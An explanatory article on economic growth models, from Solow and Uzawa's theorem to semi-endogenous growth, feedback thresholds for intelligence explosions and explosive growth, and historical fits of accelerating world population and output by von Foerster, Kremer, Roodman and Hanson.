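# Economic growth models for periods of rapid technological change

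## What is a growth model, and why do the standard ones grow steadily?

An economic growth model is a small set of equations that describes how an economy's output changes over decades. It links output to inputs (workers, machines, buildings, knowledge) and includes rules for how those inputs build up. Economists use such models to work out why people in rich countries earn many times what their great-great-grandparents earned, and how a change in saving or technology would affect later incomes.

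Most of these models are stable-growth models, in which long-run output grows at a constant or slowly changing rate. In recent years several researchers have written a different kind of model to study AI systems that help build better AI systems, and in some of these the growth rate keeps rising. The two kinds share much of their mathematics but differ in a few assumptions. Knowing why growth is steady in the standard model helps show which assumptions matter.

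### The Solow model

The usual starting point is a model that the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956. Trevor Swan, an Australian, published the essentials of the same model that year, so it is called the Solow–Swan model. *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Dimand and Spencer, 2009) recounts a speech in which Solow himself pointed out Swan's contribution half a century later.

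Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* responds to an earlier model, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which every unit of output needed fixed amounts of capital and labour. In that model, a small slip in the saving rate is enough to turn steady growth into growing unemployment or prolonged inflation. Solow traced this knife-edge instability to the fixed proportions and removed it by letting firms use more capital and less labour, or the reverse.

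The model begins with a production function, which is a rule that turns inputs into output. A convenient one is

Y = K^(1/3) (AL)^(2/3)

where Y is output per year, K is the stock of capital, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. Technology enters here as a multiplier on workers: when A doubles, each worker counts for two. If K and L both double, output doubles as well. If K alone doubles, output rises by only 26%, and the next doubling, which takes twice as many new machines as the last, adds only another 26%. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and most of what follows depends on it.

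Next come saving and depreciation. People save a fixed share s of output, all of which becomes new capital, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year:

change in K = sY − δK

Solow's own equation has no δ because he counted output after replacing worn-out capital. Most later versions show depreciation separately. The number of workers grows at a rate n and technology at a rate g, both set outside the model.

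Suppose that s is 20%, δ is 5%, n is 1% and g is 2%, and that the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output. Saving then adds 20/2.5 = 8% to the capital stock each year. Five points of that replace what wears out, so capital grows by 3%. Effective labour, AL, also grows by 3% (1% more workers, each 2% more effective). With both inputs growing at 3%, output does too, so capital is still worth 2.5 years of output and the same growth rates repeat the next year. This is a balanced growth path, on which output, capital and knowledge each grow at a constant rate and the shares of income that go to capital and to labour stay fixed. Output per person grows at 2%, the same rate as technology.

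The economy also moves to this path from other starting points. If capital is worth only 1.5 years of output, the same saving adds 13% a year to it. Capital then grows faster than effective labour, so each new machine adds less output than the one before, and the ratio of capital to output rises until it reaches 2.5. If the economy starts with too much capital, the ratio falls to the same level, because saving no longer covers the wear.

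Now let people save 30% instead of 20%. In the long run the ratio of capital to output equals s/(n + g + δ), so it rises from 0.20/0.08 = 2.5 to 0.30/0.08 = 3.75. With this production function, output per worker equals A times the square root of that ratio. It therefore ends up higher by a factor of √1.5, or about 22%. The path there looks like this:

| Years after the change | Capital / output | Income per person, compared with the old path | Growth of income per person |
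|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 3.02 | +10% | 2.6% |
| 25 | 3.42 | +17% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 3.66 | +21% | 2.1% |
| Long run | 3.75 | +22% | 2.0% |

Saving more makes a country permanently richer, but its growth rate jumps only temporarily before falling back to exactly where it was. Households gain less than 22%, since they now consume 70% of their income rather than 80%. Their consumption drops by an eighth at first and ends up about 7% higher than before.

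In Solow's model, the long-run growth rate is g, the rate of technical progress. Growth is steady because Solow assumed a constant g rather than explaining it. Later economists modeled technology as the product of research, which made it an open question whether growth would be constant or accelerate.

### Elasticities, factor shares and TFP

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. In the production function above, the elasticity of output with respect to capital is 1/3, so one percent more capital raises output by a third of a percent. If markets are competitive and each input earns what its last unit adds to output, capital's owners also receive a third of all income and workers receive two thirds. These fractions, called factor shares, match the American record fairly well for the second half of the twentieth century. In *The Facts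 of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2015) reports that capital's share averaged 34.2% from 1948 to 2000, though it had risen to 38.7% by 2012.

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Workers with and without a college education are an example of an elasticity above 1. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy, whose estimate Jones reports, put it at around 1.4, so when graduates become 10% more expensive relative to other workers, employers cut the ratio of graduates to others by roughly 14%. Capital and labour are the usual example of an elasticity below 1. Its size is still disputed, but Grossman et al., in *Balanced Growth despite Uzawa*, judge that most of the evidence puts it well below 1.

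When one input becomes abundant, its effect on output depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1. An example is an economy that starts with one unit each of capital, labour and output, where the two inputs carry equal weight. If σ is 0.5, even infinite capital only doubles output, because production requires labour and the amount of labour is fixed. If σ is 2, output grows without limit as capital increases, and capital can produce something even with no workers. The production function used so far has σ equal to exactly 1. In this borderline case, capital can raise output without limit, but only if there is some labour, and factor shares stay constant.

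Solow's original paper includes a case with σ equal to 2. If people in that economy save enough, it has no balanced growth path. Capital and income per worker rise forever, even without technical progress, because machines substitute easily for workers. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) take the central question about AI and growth to be whether machines will become close enough substitutes for workers to drive growth on their own.

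Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of capital and labour combined. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate its growth by taking the growth rate of output and subtracting the growth rates of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income. In the worked example, output grows by 3% a year. Capital accounts for 1 percentage point of this (a third of its 3% growth) and labour for about 0.7 (two thirds of its 1% growth), which leaves about 1.3 points of TFP growth.

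Some of the capital growth in that sum happens only because technology improved, so Jones uses a variant that credits that part to technology. He finds that output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013. TFP contributed 2.0 points; changes in the make-up of the workforce, such as more schooling, contributed 0.3; and a higher ratio of capital to output contributed 0.1. Most of the growth is therefore in TFP, a residual that the economist Moses Abramovitz called a "measure of our ignorance". Besides inventions, the residual includes gains from using talent better. White men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2008. Jones and three co-authors estimate that better use of talent across all occupations explains 15 to 20% of the growth in output per worker over those years.

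### Why economists wanted steady growth

Solow's model became a benchmark partly because it fits the "stylized facts" that the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a few years later, in *Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth* (1961), as regularities that any theory of growth should reproduce. Output per worker grows at a steady rate, and capital per worker also grows. The rate of return on capital, the ratio of capital to output and the shares of income that go to profits and wages show no long-run trend. (Economists usually omit a sixth fact, that growth rates differ widely between countries.) The other five all hold on a balanced growth path, so showing that a model has such a path amounts to showing that it fits Kaldor's facts.

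Kaldor's paper contained no systematic data. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, checked his list against American and British figures since the Second World War. For the United States, they draw flat lines through the data at a gross return on capital of about 11%, a capital stock worth 2.9 years of output and a labour share of 68%. These numbers are linked, because capital's share of output is the return multiplied by the ratio of capital to output (0.11 × 2.9 = 0.32). They conclude that the facts still hold as a first approximation, with some sizeable exceptions. Growth per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, and labour's share of American income has fallen since 1990. In Britain the ratio of capital to output has risen, mainly because houses became so expensive.

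Growth looks steadiest in American income per person. By Jones's figures, income per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 prices, an average of about 2% a year. The average was 1.76% from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. Income per person fell by nearly 20% in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 it was passing its earlier peak. Growth varies more over shorter periods (2.5% a year from 1950 to 1973, then 1.8% until 1995), but on a ratio scale the whole series stays close to a straight line. Jones writes that this fact, more than any other, helps to justify economists' attention to balanced growth paths. The series covers only one leading economy since 1870, and growth in earlier centuries was far slower.

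Balanced growth was also practical, because economists could write down the solution. A growth model is a set of differential equations that usually takes a computer to solve, but on a balanced growth path it reduces to a few constants. In the saving example, this is why one short formula gave the long-run effect. Herrendorf and colleagues add that the path determines where the model ends up, which makes the rest of the model easier to solve.

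Economists chose the standard models because they produce steady growth, so the fact that they produce it is no reason to expect another century of it. Solow opened his paper by writing that "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true", and added that the assumptions to worry about are those to which the conclusion is sensitive. He was criticising Harrod and Domar, but the same test applies to his own model, where the sensitive assumptions are diminishing returns to capital and a constant g. Jones (2026) reaches a similar position from the empirical side in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, noting 150 years of roughly 2% growth but judging that automating intelligence could quite possibly make growth accelerate.

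### Uzawa's theorem

In 1961 the Japanese economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved that balanced growth restricts the form technical progress can take. Jones and Scrimgeour (2004), in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, state the result for models like Solow's, with constant returns to scale and diminishing returns to each input. Suppose that such an economy is on a balanced growth path, that output per worker is rising, and that capital and labour both earn constant, positive shares of income. Then it must be possible to describe all technical progress along that path as labour-augmenting, meaning that it acts as if there were more workers. Progress that acts as if there were more machines is ruled out unless σ is 1, in which case the two descriptions are equivalent.

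Capital is accumulated from output, so on a balanced path it grows as fast as output without any improvement in technology. Labour grows more slowly, and technology has to make up the difference by making each worker more effective at the rate at which output per worker grows. If technology also made machines more effective, effective capital would grow faster than effective labour, and the shares of income going to each would drift. For example, with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) of 0.5, if effective capital per effective worker rose by 3% a year for fifty years, capital's share of income would fall from a third to about a tenth.

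Jones and Scrimgeour call the theorem very restrictive, and American growth is puzzling in light of it. Machines do seem to get better. Jones reports that the price of equipment has fallen by more than a factor of three since 1960, relative to prices in general. If σ is also well below 1, growth should not have been balanced, yet it roughly was. Economists have proposed several explanations. Trammell and Korinek describe an argument that labour is the scarce input, so inventions that make labour go further are the most profitable and firms mostly look for those. Grossman and his co-authors show that growth can stay balanced if people choose how much schooling to get and capital works better with schooling than with raw labour. *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, presents a model in which better machines and wider automation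 can offset each other, producing balanced growth even though all the progress comes inside capital goods.

Each of these explanations relies on some force to keep the balance, and none of them guarantees that the force will last. The incentive argument, for example, works only while labour is the bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek note that if machines became good substitutes for people, improving the machines would be the profitable choice.

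### Intelligence explosions and explosive growth

Two easily confused terms describe the scenarios that strain these models most. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses the term in this sense. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines a narrower version for software, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even though the stock of computer hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

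Below, "intelligence explosion" means years of progress in months. Some papers use a stricter definition, in which the equations take AI capability to infinity at a finite date. Tadepalli considers that definition reasonable too, and the two coincide in his model, but they don't have to. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives examples of growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity.

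The term "explosive growth" refers to growth of the whole economy. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as growth ten times faster than is typical in today's leading economies, and the conventional threshold is 30% a year. The economy in the worked example grows at 3% a year and doubles its output in about 23 years. At 30% a year, its output would double in less than three years.

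## When does growth fade, hold steady or run away?

Solow's model takes g, the growth rate of technology, as given. To work out whether g could rise or fall, economists add a second equation, which describes how research produces technology. Most of them use some version of this one:

dA/dt = E^λ A^φ

The left side is the speed at which technology improves. A is still the level of technology, usually called the "stock of ideas" in this literature. E is research effort, which can mean the number of researchers or, later, researchers and machines together.

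The exponent λ describes how progress changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 41% more, perhaps because several laboratories are racing towards the same discovery. The exponent φ describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. Old ideas can help, which pushes φ up, but researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries early, which pushes it down. If φ is −2, once technology has doubled, the same researchers add only a quarter as much to it per year. Its percentage growth rate is an eighth of what it was, because the level is twice as high.

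Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = E^λ A^(φ−1)

With a fixed amount of research effort, growth fades if φ is below 1, holds steady if φ is exactly 1, and rises if φ is above 1. Technology keeps advancing even as its growth fades. For example, if φ is −2 and technology starts out growing at 2% a year, the same research effort yields growth of 0.5% after 50 years and 0.3% after 100. By then, technology is 1.9 times as advanced as at the start. Steady growth of 2% would have made it about seven times as advanced.

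### Romer's case and Jones's objection

In 1990 the American economist Paul Romer published a model in which φ and λ are both 1. A fixed number of researchers then produces constant growth forever, so the model explains steady growth as a result of deliberate research instead of assuming it. In the model, governments also have a great deal of power over growth, because a country that permanently doubles its number of researchers permanently doubles its growth rate, say from 2% to 4%.

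The number of researchers in rich countries multiplied during the twentieth century, but growth did not speed up to match. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, raised this objection to a group of models that shared Romer's prediction, and proposed a modified version that fits the record. In it, φ is below 1, so growth stays steady only if research effort keeps rising.

Let research effort grow at a rate n (in Solow's model n was the growth of the workforce). The factor E^λ then grows by λn a year, while A^(φ−1) shrinks by (1−φ)g a year. Growth is constant when the two cancel:

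g = λn/(1−φ)

With λ = 1, φ = −2 and n = 1%, growth is 0.33% a year. Trammell and Korinek point out that the economy tends to return to this rate after a disturbance. Growth slows if technology gets ahead of its path, because new ideas are then unusually hard to find, and speeds up if technology falls behind. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends mainly on the growth of the population that supplies the researchers, which is set outside the model.

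In this model, doubling the number of researchers works much like saving more in Solow's model. Growth rises at first, then gradually returns to its old rate. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, technology ends up permanently 26% higher than it would have been. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, traces this sensitivity to scale to the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. A larger population therefore generally raises either the long-run growth rate, as in Romer's model, or the long-run level of income, as in this one.

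Research effort has grown faster than population because a rising share of people do research, but that share can't rise forever. Once it levels off, n falls to the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1% a year and φ = −2, the formula gives economic growth of only 0.33% a year. A stable-growth model can therefore fit the century of steady 2% growth that the standard models set out to explain and still forecast a slowdown.

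### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The standard evidence that φ is below 1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which splits growth into the effective number of researchers and their productivity. Research productivity is constant in Romer's model, but it was falling sharply in the industries, products and firms the paper examined, while research effort rose.

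Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density. By the time of their study, maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If Romer's values had held for chips, 18 times as many researchers would have made density double 18 times as often.

For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek quote the study's estimate of φ as −2.1. A more common summary of such evidence is the returns to research effort, r, which is a technology's growth rate divided by that of the research effort behind it on a steady path. From the formula above, r = λ/(1−φ). Trammell and Korinek put r at about 1/3 for the whole economy, so research effort must grow by 3% for every 1% of growth in technology. For semiconductors they get about 5, since the research workforce grew a fifth as fast as the efficiency of chips. That figure is probably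 too high, because it assumes chipmakers gained nothing from research in other industries.

Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but to very different degrees. If λ is 1, an r of 5 corresponds to a φ of 0.8, so each percentage point of improvement in chips was only slightly harder than the last. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by Bloom and his co-authors rules out φ = 1, but a technology whose ideas get harder to find can still run away if it feeds back into its own research.

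The estimate for the whole economy may also need revising, because the average ability of researchers may have declined as more people went into research. Growth in the number of researchers would then overstate growth in research effort. Ekerdt and Wu, whose work Trammell and Korinek cite, correct for this and get an r of about 3/5 instead of 1/3.

Other economists explain the same facts without assuming that ideas get harder to find. In *Growth Without Scale Effects*, Young (1995) suggested that a bigger market leads to more kinds of product, and that each kind may need its own research to keep improving. Total research then rises while the growth rate stays the same. Trammell and Korinek describe two possible limits on growth. If experiments have to be done one after another, adding researchers raises growth only up to a ceiling. And if an innovator's profits last only until someone makes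 a better product, very fast innovation would shrink those profits so much that nobody would fund the research.

All of these accounts fit the past, when the number of researchers rose but growth did not speed up. Their predictions differ if machines vastly expand the supply of research. In Jones's account, growth then speeds up, at least for a while, because a shortage of researchers was holding it back. If there is a ceiling on parallel research, growth soon levels off again. These accounts are hard to distinguish using data on human researchers, partly because studies like that of Bloom and his colleagues estimate only r, the ratio of λ to 1−φ, and the same ratio can come from two large numbers or two small ones. The rest of this section uses Jones's equation, since most models of runaway growth build on it.

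### When technology expands its own research

So far research effort has grown for outside reasons. Now suppose that better technology itself adds to research effort. This would happen if machines could do research. Output per worker grows with A, and if people save a constant share of it, the stock of research machines grows in proportion to A as well. (Over most of history, population may have played the part of the machines, as better farming fed more people and some of them had ideas.)

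With E proportional to A, and the number of people fixed, the equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^λ × A^φ = A^(λ+φ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The sum λ+φ is the feedback strength, Φ. When technology rises by one percent, the speed of improvement rises by Φ percent. Part of that is the direct effect of old ideas on new ones (φ), and part is the effect of the extra research effort (λ). The growth rate is proportional to A^(Φ−1), so there are three regimes:

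- If Φ is below 1, growth fades as technology advances.
- If Φ is exactly 1, growth holds steady.
- If Φ is above 1, growth rises as technology advances.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same test to AI that helps with AI research. They call the top regime self-sustaining acceleration, provided growth speeds up while outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed. When the feedback takes several routes, they find Φ by multiplying the elasticities along each route from A back to dA/dt, then adding the products. For example, if a 1% better technology raised research effort by only 0.5%, the research route would contribute λ/2 instead of λ. With the semiconductor values (λ = 1, φ = 0.8), this would lower Φ from 1.8 to 1.3.

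For the whole economy, with λ = 1 and φ = −2, Φ is −1, so growth would fade even if machines did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues argue that machines able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines improve at finding them. I. J. Good had thought such machines would "unquestionably" set one off.

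Many papers instead test whether r is above 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same test, since Φ is above 1 when λ+φ > 1, which is equivalent to λ/(1−φ) > 1. If φ is 1 or more, r has no sensible value, and growth doesn't fade even with fixed research effort. If r is 1/3, for example, multiplying research effort by eight makes technology twice as advanced. That supports twice as much research, which raises technology by only another 26%, and the effect dies out. If r is above 1, each round is larger than the one before.

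Cunningham and colleagues, and Trammell and Korinek in the later version of their survey, write β where this section writes 1−φ, so a β of 3 is the same as a φ of −2. In their notation, r is λ/β, and growth runs away if λ is greater than β.

Feedback too weak to run away can still raise growth. If the population grows at rate n while research machines per person grow with technology, research effort grows at g + n. On a steady path g = r(g + n), which gives

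g = rn/(1−r)

With r = 1/3 and n = 1%, growth is 0.5% a year, compared with 0.33% when only people do research. With r = 0.9, it would be 9% a year. So growth is already very fast when r is just below 1, rather than jumping from ordinary to explosive as r crosses 1.

### How soon would it happen?

When Φ is above 1, technology in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date. If Φ = 2, for example, the growth rate doubles every time technology doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Starting from growth of 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 50 years.

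A general formula for the date comes from looking at 1/g. Because g is proportional to A^(Φ−1), the growth rate itself grows at the rate (Φ−1)g, so

dg/dt = (Φ−1)g², which is the same as d(1/g)/dt = −(Φ−1)

So 1/g falls by the same amount, Φ−1, every year. When it reaches zero, growth is infinite. Starting from an initial growth rate g, that takes

1/((Φ−1)g) years

Every case in the table starts with technology growing at 2% a year (g = 2%), so 1/g starts at 50. If Φ is 2, 1/g falls by one a year and reaches zero after 50 years. Reaching zero takes 100 years if Φ is 1.5 and 1,000 years if Φ is 1.05.

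| Feedback strength (Φ) | Growth after 45 years | Technology after 45 years (start = 1) | Years until the equations reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.7% | 1.7 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 2.1 | never |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.5 | never |
| 1.05 | 2.1% | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 3.6% | 3.3 | 100 |
| 2 | 20% | 10 | 50 |

An explosion in the mathematical sense can therefore be extremely slow. With Φ at 1.05, technology takes 34 years to double for the first time, compared with just under 35 with steady growth, and after a century it is growing by 2.2% a year. These differences are too small to notice in noisy economic data.

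The starting growth rate matters as much as the strength of the feedback. With Φ = 1.5, the model has a technology that already improves by 100% a year reaching infinity in two years, compared with a hundred years for one that improves by 2% a year. This is one reason why forecasts for AI software, which improves far faster than the economy grows, can be much more dramatic than forecasts for output, even with the same exponents.

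Knowing r isn't enough to predict when an explosion would happen. If λ = 1 and φ = 0.8, r is 5 and Φ is 1.8, so growth that starts at 2% explodes after about 60 years. If λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.96, r is still 5, but Φ is 1.16 and the explosion takes about 310 years. Researchers can usually estimate r from data, but not λ and φ separately, so they can have evidence that a technology would run away without knowing much about how quickly.

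In larger models, too, runaway growth can take decades to arrive. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates an economy that gradually automates both production and research. With the model based on the American private sector as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In a deliberately extreme version, where the whole economy automates like the computer industry, incomes become infinite, but only around 2060, because the tasks that still need people hold output back for decades. Jones and Tonetti warn that the draft is preliminary and its numbers may change.

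### Type I and Type II explosions

Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of growth explosion, using labels from an earlier paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Jones's equation with Φ above 1 gives a Type II explosion in technology.

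Romer's equation gives a Type I explosion if the number of researchers keeps growing. With λ = 1 and n = 1%, the growth rate grows by 1% a year, so it goes from 2% to 4% in about 70 years and to 8% in about 140, but it never becomes infinite. For output to keep pace, technology may have to improve machines as well as workers. If capital and labour are poor substitutes and only workers become more effective, saving eventually can't supply them with enough capital, and output growth hits a limit.

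The labels Type I and Type II are a poor guide to how fast an economy grows. After 100 years, growth is 5.4% in that Type I example and 2.2% in the Type II example with Φ = 1.05. The Type I economy grows faster until the last few weeks of the thousand years.

Trammell and Korinek treat a Type II explosion as physically impossible, since no economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. They say the same of exponential growth that lasts forever. At 2% a year, output would multiply by about 10^86 in ten thousand years. They think either kind of equation can describe growth until something like land or energy becomes scarce enough to limit production.

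Growth becomes infinite in the equation because Φ stays constant while technology rises without limit, but any estimate of Φ covers only a limited range of technology. If growth again starts at 2% a year, Φ determines how far the equation must be extrapolated to reach 30%, the conventional threshold for explosive growth. With Φ = 2, growth reaches 30% when technology has improved by a factor of 15, about three years before the infinite date. American income per person has risen by roughly the same factor since 1870, so the extrapolation is long but not absurd. With Φ = 1.05, technology would first have to improve by a factor of more than 10^23, and there is no reason to think that an exponent estimated today would still hold by then.

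The date in the formula is best understood as a deadline by which Φ must have fallen or some other limit must have taken hold. This could happen well before growth reaches 30%. Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change as inputs such as data or computing power run short, so an acceleration that sustains itself at one level of technology may prove temporary. Even a temporary acceleration could matter a great deal. With Φ = 2, technology is ten times as advanced after 45 years, and it would keep that gain even if the feedback then stopped.

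## Has growth in the past been steady or accelerating?

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, but growth in world output has accelerated over the past ten thousand years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) reports that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Growth in 2100 will still be about 2% a year if the American trend continues, but will reach 30% within a few decades if the world trend does.

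Both records can be right because the American figures measure average income in one leading economy, while the world figures measure total output. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) explains that most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so nearly all earlier growth in output came from population growth. The acceleration also seems to have paused. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double. The first doubling after the year 0 took 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, falling to 15 by 1975, but the next took 20.

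### A curve that reaches infinity in November 2026

In 1960 three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded. The engineers assumed the opposite for humans, who can communicate and work together:

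dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

N is the number of people, and a and k are constants to estimate. The best fit had k at 0.99, which makes the exponent 2.01. That exponent is the feedback strength (Φ), and because it is above 1, the population in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date. The solution is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The engineers called this date "doomsday", presumably in jest, according to Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

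| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the curve predicted new population data well. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming* that the actual population was even ahead of the curve in 1994. But population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. By 1990, matching the curve required growth of 2.7%, while the actual rate in the 1980s was 1.8%. The curve's failure was therefore visible in growth rates well before the actual population fell below it.

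### More people, more ideas

The engineers had no economic explanation for their equation. Kremer, an economist, supplied one by combining two old ideas.

In Thomas Malthus's model, the amount of land is fixed, so twice as many people produce less than twice as much food. The population grows when incomes are above subsistence, which pushes them back down, and shrinks when they are below it. Technology therefore determines how many people the land can support. If landowners receive a third of income, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

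The other idea is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody can use the invention, so twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast. The inventions produce more food, which supports more people, so the growth rate of population follows that of technology. Population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its size, which gives a Φ of 2 and nearly reproduces the engineers' equation.

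Kremer used population estimates from one million BC to 1990 to test whether larger populations grow faster. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year. Growth was below 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC. It averaged 0.037% from then until the year 1, 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600, and about 2% in the 1960s. Kremer argues that population size would not have predicted population growth if technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population.

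For another test, he used regions that lost contact with each other around 10,000 BC, when the ice caps melted and the sea flooded the land bridges. If all of them started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster technologically.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
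| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

In 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs and bone needles. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The probability of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance is 1 in 24.

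This test is useful because it depends much less on guesses about ancient populations. Still, four regions are a small sample, and they differed in the quality of their land as well as its area. The model also matches the order of the regions' population densities better than the densities themselves. When Kremer fitted it to the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate of the actual density.

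Kremer's equation also fits modern research data poorly. He assumed that φ, the effect of past ideas on the search for new ones, is 1, but Bloom and colleagues estimate that it is about −2 for the modern American economy. With φ at −2, Kremer's feedback loop would produce hardly any acceleration if land's share were a third, though growth would still accelerate if it were a tenth. So even if his account of history is right, it doesn't show how strong the same kind of feedback would be today.

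### Why the loop broke

In Kremer's simple model, people use all the gains from better technology to have more children, so incomes don't rise. In his fuller version, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise. Once people are rich enough, they start having fewer children as their incomes grow. This is part of the demographic transition, the move from high to low birth and death rates. Davidson dates the break in the feedback loop between technology and population to about 1880.

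After that, better technology still raised output, but the extra output no longer produced extra people to do research. Growth then settled at a steady rate, as in the semi-endogenous model. A single theory can therefore explain both the acceleration while output determined the population and the steady growth afterwards. But both facts were already known when the theory was developed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

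Davidson argues that AI could restart this loop. If AI systems could do the work of researchers and other workers, people could spend output on computers to run more of them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* makes the same argument, treating AI as a form of labour that people can accumulate by investing, as they now accumulate machines. Falling fertility wouldn't interrupt this loop, because it doesn't depend on people having more children. But it requires AI that can replace people very widely, and population history offers no evidence on whether that will happen.

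### An explosion in 2047?

Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, repeated the engineers' exercise using total output instead of population. His series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends with $74 trillion in 2019. He let growth depend on the level of output and added random shocks, such as plagues, whose effects persist. He hoped the shocks would make infinite output possible in the model rather than inevitable.

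Starting from 2019, the fitted model puts the median date of infinite output at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. It gives a probability of 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. These estimates assume that the model's equation still applies, so they leave out the most important uncertainty.

Roodman checked this by fitting the model to the data before a given date, simulating many paths forward and seeing where actual output ranked among them. If the model were right, these rankings would be spread evenly from low to high. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in about 90% or more of the simulations, and output at all four dates tested since 1990 ranked low. So the model underpredicted the industrial take-off and overpredicted recent growth. The gap widens from here, since output on his fitted curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would take average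 growth of about 11% a year from 2019, compared with less than 4% between 2000 and 2019.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. In one of his simulations, the economy uses up its natural resources during the take-off and then collapses. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), also gives the usual reasons for expecting growth of 2.5% or less: population growth is slowing, and poor countries will have less catching up to do as they approach the technological frontier.

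### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

The same history can also look like long periods of steady growth with rare jumps between them. The economist Robin Hanson fitted this pattern to estimates of world output going back two million years. In the version he prefers in Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, there are three modes of growth:

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part |
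|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson's equation blends farming into industry very gradually. His model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best smooth curve of the type the engineers used. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for jumps, because his model has more adjustable parameters.

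Each new mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another transition were similar, world output would double about every two weeks, and Hanson thinks the change could come within a century. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode.

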